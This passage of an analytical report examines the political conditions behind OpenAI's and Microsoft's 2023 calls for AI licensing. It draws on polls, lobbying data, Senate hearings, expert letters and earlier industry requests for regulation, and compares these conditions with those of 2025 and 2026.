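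Altman's reversal in 2025 is weak evidence that he was insincere in 2023, because sincere supporters of licensing also had reasons to change their minds. One was concern about who would run the agency. The James Madison Institute argues that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power", and a supporter could have come to fear that while caring just as much about dangerous models. Another was competition from China, since a license that slows only American developers improves safety less if others catch up.

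Altman's reversal is only weak evidence that he was insincere in 2023, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone initially thinks he was equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Suppose also that 60% of sincere executives would have changed position by 2025, given how much had happened, and 80% of insincere ones would have. The reversal would then raise the probability that he was insincere from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%.

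Anthropic also changed its position, but in the opposite direction. In 2024 it wanted to limit California's power to act before any harm occurred, and in 2026 it wanted the federal government to be able to block a release. Few people would conclude from this change that its earlier caution was a pretense.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the three OpenAI founders who signed "Governance of superintelligence" in May 2023, left the company a year later. Greg Brockman, another signer, stayed. In 2025, he and Andreessen's firm became leading donors to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws.

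## Polls, lobbying records and earlier cases: which political conditions made the endorsements possible

Six conditions might explain why OpenAI and Microsoft called for licensing in 2023: public worry after ChatGPT, senators' regret over social media, warnings from experts, weak organized opposition, openings in government, and the absence of a bill. The desire for goodwill or an advantage over rivals doesn't explain the timing, because a company can have those motives in any year.

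Polls and lobbying records are good evidence that a political condition existed but poor evidence that it influenced a particular executive or senator. Dates can help rule out some influences, since an event in June cannot have caused testimony given in May.

### Public worry after ChatGPT

Americans became more worried about AI in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports a survey of 11,201 adults from July 31 to August 6. In it, 52% said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 38% in December 2022. The other choices were more excited than concerned, or equally both. Concern rose by 16 points even among people who had heard a lot about AI, so unfamiliarity does not explain the increase.

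Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reported an online Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults, taken from May 9 to 15, in which 61% agreed that AI posed risks to humanity and 22% disagreed. Donald Trump's 2020 voters were more worried than Joe Biden's, by 70% to 60%, so a Republican senator had little reason to think his voters would find the subject silly. But Reuters published the results on May 17, the day after Altman testified, so the hearing was not a response to them.

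Hawley gave better evidence that public attention mattered when he told the witnesses in May that the subcommittee could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Public attention explains why the Senate took up AI, but not why anyone proposed licenses.

#### What people thought of licenses

Unlike the two polls above, a July poll of 1,001 voters covered licenses. AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* reports that voters supported, by 64% to 13%, a policy that would require a license for any organization producing advanced models, along with safety evaluations of those models and audits by independent experts.

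The question combined three rules, so someone who cared only about audits would probably have said yes. The institute also campaigns for strict regulation, and it paid the polling firm YouGov to run the survey. A separate question is more useful because it describes the burden of proof that a strong license puts on a company. About as many voters (65%) wanted developers to show that advanced models were safe before releasing them, and 11% opposed this.

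Monmouth University (2023) had asked a similar question in January, well before Altman's testimony, in a poll it funded itself. It telephoned 805 adults and asked whether they favored "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence" in the way the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. 55% were in favor and 41% were against. The margin of error was 5.7 points on each figure and about 11 points on the 14-point lead, so a majority for the agency was likely but not certain.

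Monmouth also found that 70% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans supported the agency. Hawley and Graham were therefore not following Republican opinion, at least as it stood in January, when they endorsed a licensing body. Republicans may have been more willing to accept "regulation" than a new agency. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys, found similar support for AI regulation in both parties.

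The same review found that fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important political issue. A senator could endorse a license, or fail to write the bill, without much risk of losing votes. The AI Policy Institute acknowledged that AI was less salient than other topics because its effects had so far been moderate.

Companies that asked for strict rules may have gained some goodwill. In September 2023, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows voters oppose open sourcing AI models*, 68% of voters thought that companies advocating strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for people generally. This is consistent with the idea that endorsing licensing was an easy way to get good publicity, but a poll cannot show that OpenAI or Microsoft endorsed it for that reason.

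#### Whether opinion later changed

Pew kept asking its question. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the share of adults who were more concerned than excited:

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| **November 2021** (slightly different wording) | 37% |
| **December 2022** | 38% |
| **August 2023** | 52% |
| **August 2024** | 51% |
| **June 2025** | 50% |
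| **June 2026** | 52% |

The public was as worried about AI in 2025 as it had been in 2023, but in 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that a heavy-handed approval system would be disastrous. Public worry alone was therefore not enough to make him support licensing.

Support for regulation has grown recently. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found in October 2026 that 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up six points in ten months. Among Republicans, 61% did. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% favored requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down.

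People can want AI rules without trusting those who would write them. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that another Pew survey in 2026 found that 67% of adults did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% did not trust companies. A licensing office would depend on trust in both, since its officials would review evidence that came mostly from the applicants.

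### Regret over social media

Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing a recording in which an imitation of his voice read remarks written by ChatGPT. He later said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, and listed consequences including online predators and toxic content that harmed children. He wanted Congress to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real".

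Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said that the previous week it had approved four bills on the abuse of children through social media. The issue had gone almost two decades without attention. All four votes were unanimous, which Durbin could not remember happening before on an issue so important. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said later in the hearing that Congress must not be as late with generative AI as it had been with social media.

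This is unusually direct evidence about motive, since Blumenthal and Durbin raised the subject before any witness had spoken. But it explains their hurry better than the choice of licensing. Blumenthal named Section 230 as the mistake, and the obvious way to avoid repeating it is to let injured people sue. The framework did include a right to sue, along with the license requirement.

Graham provides the clearest link between social media and licensing. In July 2023, he and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. The bill would have created a commission to license the largest online platforms, with the power to revoke a license for repeated, serious violations. When Graham argued to Altman for a licensing agency two months earlier, he was probably applying to AI a remedy he already favored for companies such as Facebook.

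Despite regret, the Senate did not move any faster. Durbin reminded his colleagues that it existed to "slow things down" and not react to public sentiment.

### Warnings from experts

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Elon Musk signed it, as did Marcus, Bengio and Russell, the three of whom had testified before the subcommittee by the end of July.

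The letter is best known for proposing a pause, but its signatories also called for new regulatory authorities for AI, oversight of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, a system of auditing and certification, and liability for harm. Much of this resembles what Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in September. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement, from the month before the letter, that independent review before training future systems might become important "at some point", and said that point had arrived.

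There is good evidence that the letter reached the subcommittee. Hawley asked the witnesses about it, and Blumenthal put a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, dated the day before the hearing, into the official record. The letter may also have made licensing look moderate by comparison. Altman opposed a pause, and proposing licenses for later models let him take the danger seriously without stopping OpenAI's work. This is a guess about his tactics, and he never described his position that way.

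The second warning came on May 30, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement appeared two weeks after Altman's testimony and five days after Microsoft's paper, so it cannot have caused either, but it could have influenced the senators over the summer.

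*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as signatories of the statement on extinction risk. All three signed within weeks of their companies' comments to the Commerce Department, but those comments favored different policies. OpenAI supported a license, Anthropic wanted registration and tests, and Google argued against a new AI department.

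### Few frontier companies and little organized opposition

Licensing was easier to endorse because it would have applied to few companies. Only a handful of developers could train a frontier model in 2023, and Altman told the senators that the number would stay small. Under a high threshold, thousands of other AI companies would have had no immediate costs to object to.

Those companies were also only beginning to organize in Washington. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) reports that the number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. Much of the increase came after the May hearing. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, found that just over 350 groups had reported AI lobbying by the end of September (*Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall*, 2024).

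Tech Edition (2025) gives OpenSecrets' count for 2024, and Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* gives the count for 2025. Tanglis and O'Grady, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted individual lobbyists instead.

| | Organizations lobbying on AI | Lobbyists working on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2022** | 158 | 1,332 | 11% |
| **2023** | 451 | 2,210 | 17% |
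| **2024** | 648 | 3,101 | 24% |
| **2025** | 774 | 3,570 | 26% |

All the counts rise steeply in 2023, but the totals depend on the method. Later versions of the 2023 count are a little higher, at 458 and 460. An earlier Public Citizen study, summarized in Common Dreams' *What's Scarier Than Unchecked AI?* (2024), found 272 clients in 2022 and 566 in 2023. Tanglis and O'Grady's figures are larger because they also searched for data centers and autonomous vehicles.

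None of the lobbying figures records what the lobbyists asked for. A disclosure form may mention AI only because a defense contractor wants funding for a drone, and a company that supports licensing counts the same as one that opposes it. The figures show that few groups were organized to fight over AI policy when Altman testified, but not how many would have fought a licensing bill.

Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) reported that OpenAI began lobbying in 2023 and spent $260,000 that year. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet each spent more than $10 million on all subjects, according to Henshall, so OpenAI's budget was less than 3% of any of theirs. Senators listened to Altman because of ChatGPT, so he hardly needed a large lobbying operation, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, already had one.

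Henshall also contrasted many companies' cooperative attitude in public with their behavior in closed-door meetings. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* described lobbyists explaining AI to lawmakers and their staff with slides and briefing papers. Lawmakers and lobbyists judged the campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI had moved. Public opposition may therefore have been weak only because opponents had nothing specific to oppose yet.

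### Openings in government

The idea of an AI agency was already circulating in Congress when Altman called for one in May 2023. The Hill's *78 percent say AI-written news articles would be a bad thing* (2023) noted that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had proposed a separate federal agency for AI in The New York Times that January.

#### The White House

On May 4, twelve days before the hearing, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Anthropic at the White House. President Biden stopped by. Harris told them they had an ethical, moral and legal responsibility for the safety of their products. The same day, the administration announced $140 million for research institutes and said several developers would let the public test their models at a hacking conference in August.

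The meeting gave the executives reason to expect some kind of regulation, and a company that expects rules may prefer to propose them itself. But the measures announced that day were voluntary or concerned the government's own spending and use of AI. Google and Anthropic also attended, and they did not go on to call for licensing.

Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024) found that the number of lobbyists hired to lobby the White House on AI grew from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, when Biden signed his executive order on AI.

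#### A pair of senators, and a rival process

Blumenthal called Hawley his "partner in this effort" at the start of the May hearing, and together they controlled the subcommittee's agenda on AI. Their partnership probably mattered more to the framework than any other political condition. A licensing plan from Blumenthal alone would have looked like ordinary Democratic support for regulation, and one from Hawley alone would have had little chance in a Senate run by Democrats. The partnership explains less about Altman's endorsement, because he made it before either senator had proposed licenses.

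Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, was running a separate process with two Republicans and another Democrat. On September 13, the day after Brad Smith testified, Schumer held a closed forum that more than 60 senators attended. The guests included Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Schumer said afterward that he had asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that everyone had raised a hand.

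Hawley refused to attend Schumer's forum and called it a cocktail party for big technology companies. The forum came too late to have contributed to the endorsements, and it may have made a licensing law less likely, since Schumer, not Blumenthal or Hawley, controlled the Senate's schedule. When Schumer's group published its conclusions in May 2024, it recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and development but did not recommend a licensing regime.

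#### Europe's pending law

The European Parliament was preparing to vote on its version of the AI Act when Altman testified. OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels at the time, and a large company facing European rules has a reason to want less burdensome American ones. The European draft could have encouraged OpenAI and Microsoft to offer Congress a proposal, but the idea of licensing did not come from the draft, which did not require a license for general-purpose models.

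### Agreement without a bill

No bill to license frontier models existed when Altman testified, and none existed in September. Without a bill to consider, Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman could all agree in Schumer's show of hands that the government had a role, because nobody had asked them to define that role. The AI Policy Institute's poll question similarly let voters approve of a license, tests and audits together without choosing among them.

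Agreement was harder to keep once legislators supplied details, as OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 suggests.

Vagueness made agreement easier, but Microsoft was willing to accept at least one unwelcome detail in an outline. The framework mentioned GPT-4 by name, which made it specific enough to threaten a Microsoft product that used OpenAI's technology, and Smith supported the framework anyway.

### Two earlier requests for regulation

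#### Microsoft and facial recognition

In July 2018, Smith asked Congress to regulate facial recognition. Microsoft was under pressure because the month before, more than 100 of its employees had signed a letter opposing its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Smith suggested a bipartisan expert commission but mostly posed questions.

By December he had proposed that companies let outsiders test their software for accuracy and bias, that people review any decision with serious consequences, that businesses post notices where they used the technology, and that police get a court order before tracking a particular person in public, except in emergencies.

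In March 2020, Washington, Microsoft's home state, enacted a facial recognition law that included several elements of those proposals. Its sponsor, state senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft. The law mainly governed state and local agencies rather than private businesses. The American Civil Liberties Union of Washington opposed it and wanted a moratorium on government use instead. That June, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a federal law regulating it. Congress still had not passed one when Smith testified in September 2023.

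The 2018 episode makes lack of time a weaker excuse for the vagueness of 2023. Smith took five months in 2018 to get from general questions to rules a legislature could adapt. In the almost four months between *Governing AI* and his September testimony, Microsoft did not add a compute figure or a ground for refusing a license. Frontier models are harder to test than face-matching software, though.

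#### Facebook and internet regulation

Facebook made a broader request in March 2019, when Zuckerberg wrote in The Washington Post that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving personal data between services. A year earlier, news had broken that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users.

In March 2021, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a House committee that large platforms should keep their protection under Section 230 only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content. A third party would decide what counted as adequate. Critics answered that Facebook already had such systems and that smaller competitors would struggle to build them. OpenAI met a similar objection in 2023.

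By May 2023, Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on any of Zuckerberg's four subjects. The Federal Trade Commission, however, used its existing powers to fine Facebook $5 billion in July 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. In 2022, the European Union adopted its Digital Services Act, which imposed duties on large platforms regardless of what Zuckerberg had asked for.

#### What the cases have in common with 2023

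Microsoft and Facebook both asked for rules while they were under public criticism and Congress was not close to passing any. In 2023 Congress was equally far from passing a law, but OpenAI was in a better position because it was admired as well as feared. Microsoft and Facebook made their requests without warnings of extinction or two sympathetic senators from opposite parties, so a technology company can ask for regulation without either. Those conditions may still help explain why OpenAI asked for something as strong as a license.

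The cases also suggest that an endorsement seldom produces a federal law by itself. Only the most detailed request led to a statute, and it did so in a state where the company had unusual influence. Two cases are too few to tell whether the detail or the influence mattered more.

### Which conditions had gone by 2025

| Condition | May to September 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public worry** | 52% more concerned than excited | 50% |
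| **Regret over social media** | Senators cite it as a reason to act on AI | Still present, in bills on child safety and liability |
| **Expert warnings** | New and widely reported | Still present, including an October call to prohibit superintelligence |
| **Organized opposition** | 451 organizations lobbying on AI, many of them new to it | 774 organizations, and political groups with large budgets |
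| **The White House** | Presses companies for safety commitments | Wants American AI companies to succeed |
| **Blumenthal and Hawley** | Working together on a license | Working together on a testing bill |
| **Europe's law** | Pending | In force |
| **Bills on frontier models** | None with a license | Several drafts with definitions and penalties |

The White House's position changed most. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reported that the White House's desire to see companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic succeed had largely displaced discussion of how to regulate them. Axios called this "a far cry" from the days when Altman came to Washington in support of broad regulation.

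OpenAI raised its lobbying spending from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The lobbying also had a clearer purpose by then, as a federal law to override state AI rules was a dominant subject that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

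Worry, regret and expert warnings all continued into 2025, and Blumenthal and Hawley were still working together, but neither Altman nor Smith renewed the call for a license. Those four conditions were therefore not enough to produce an endorsement, though they may have been necessary in 2023. The other conditions all changed within about two years, while Chinese competition was also growing, so their effects are hard to separate.

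Events in 2026 offer a little evidence about which conditions mattered. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one. Lobbying had grown again, with OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spending about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. OpenAI asked for mandatory federal rules that quarter. A company can evidently ask for compulsory rules even when the president is reluctant and lobbying is heavy. However, OpenAI did not clearly ask for a license this time, and by then officials had held back models without a statute.

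Comparing companies is more informative than comparing years. In 2023, Google, IBM, Anthropic and Meta faced the same polls, open letters, senators and White House as OpenAI and Microsoft, but none of them called for licensing. National conditions can explain why so many companies discussed regulation that summer, but not why only OpenAI and Microsoft, which were business partners, supported licensing.

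A single episode cannot show which of the six conditions mattered most. Each may be present or absent, which makes 64 possible combinations, and the summer of 2023 is only one of them. Researchers could learn more from private records, such as OpenAI's drafts of the May testimony or notes from Altman and Blumenthal's conversations before the hearing, than from another poll.
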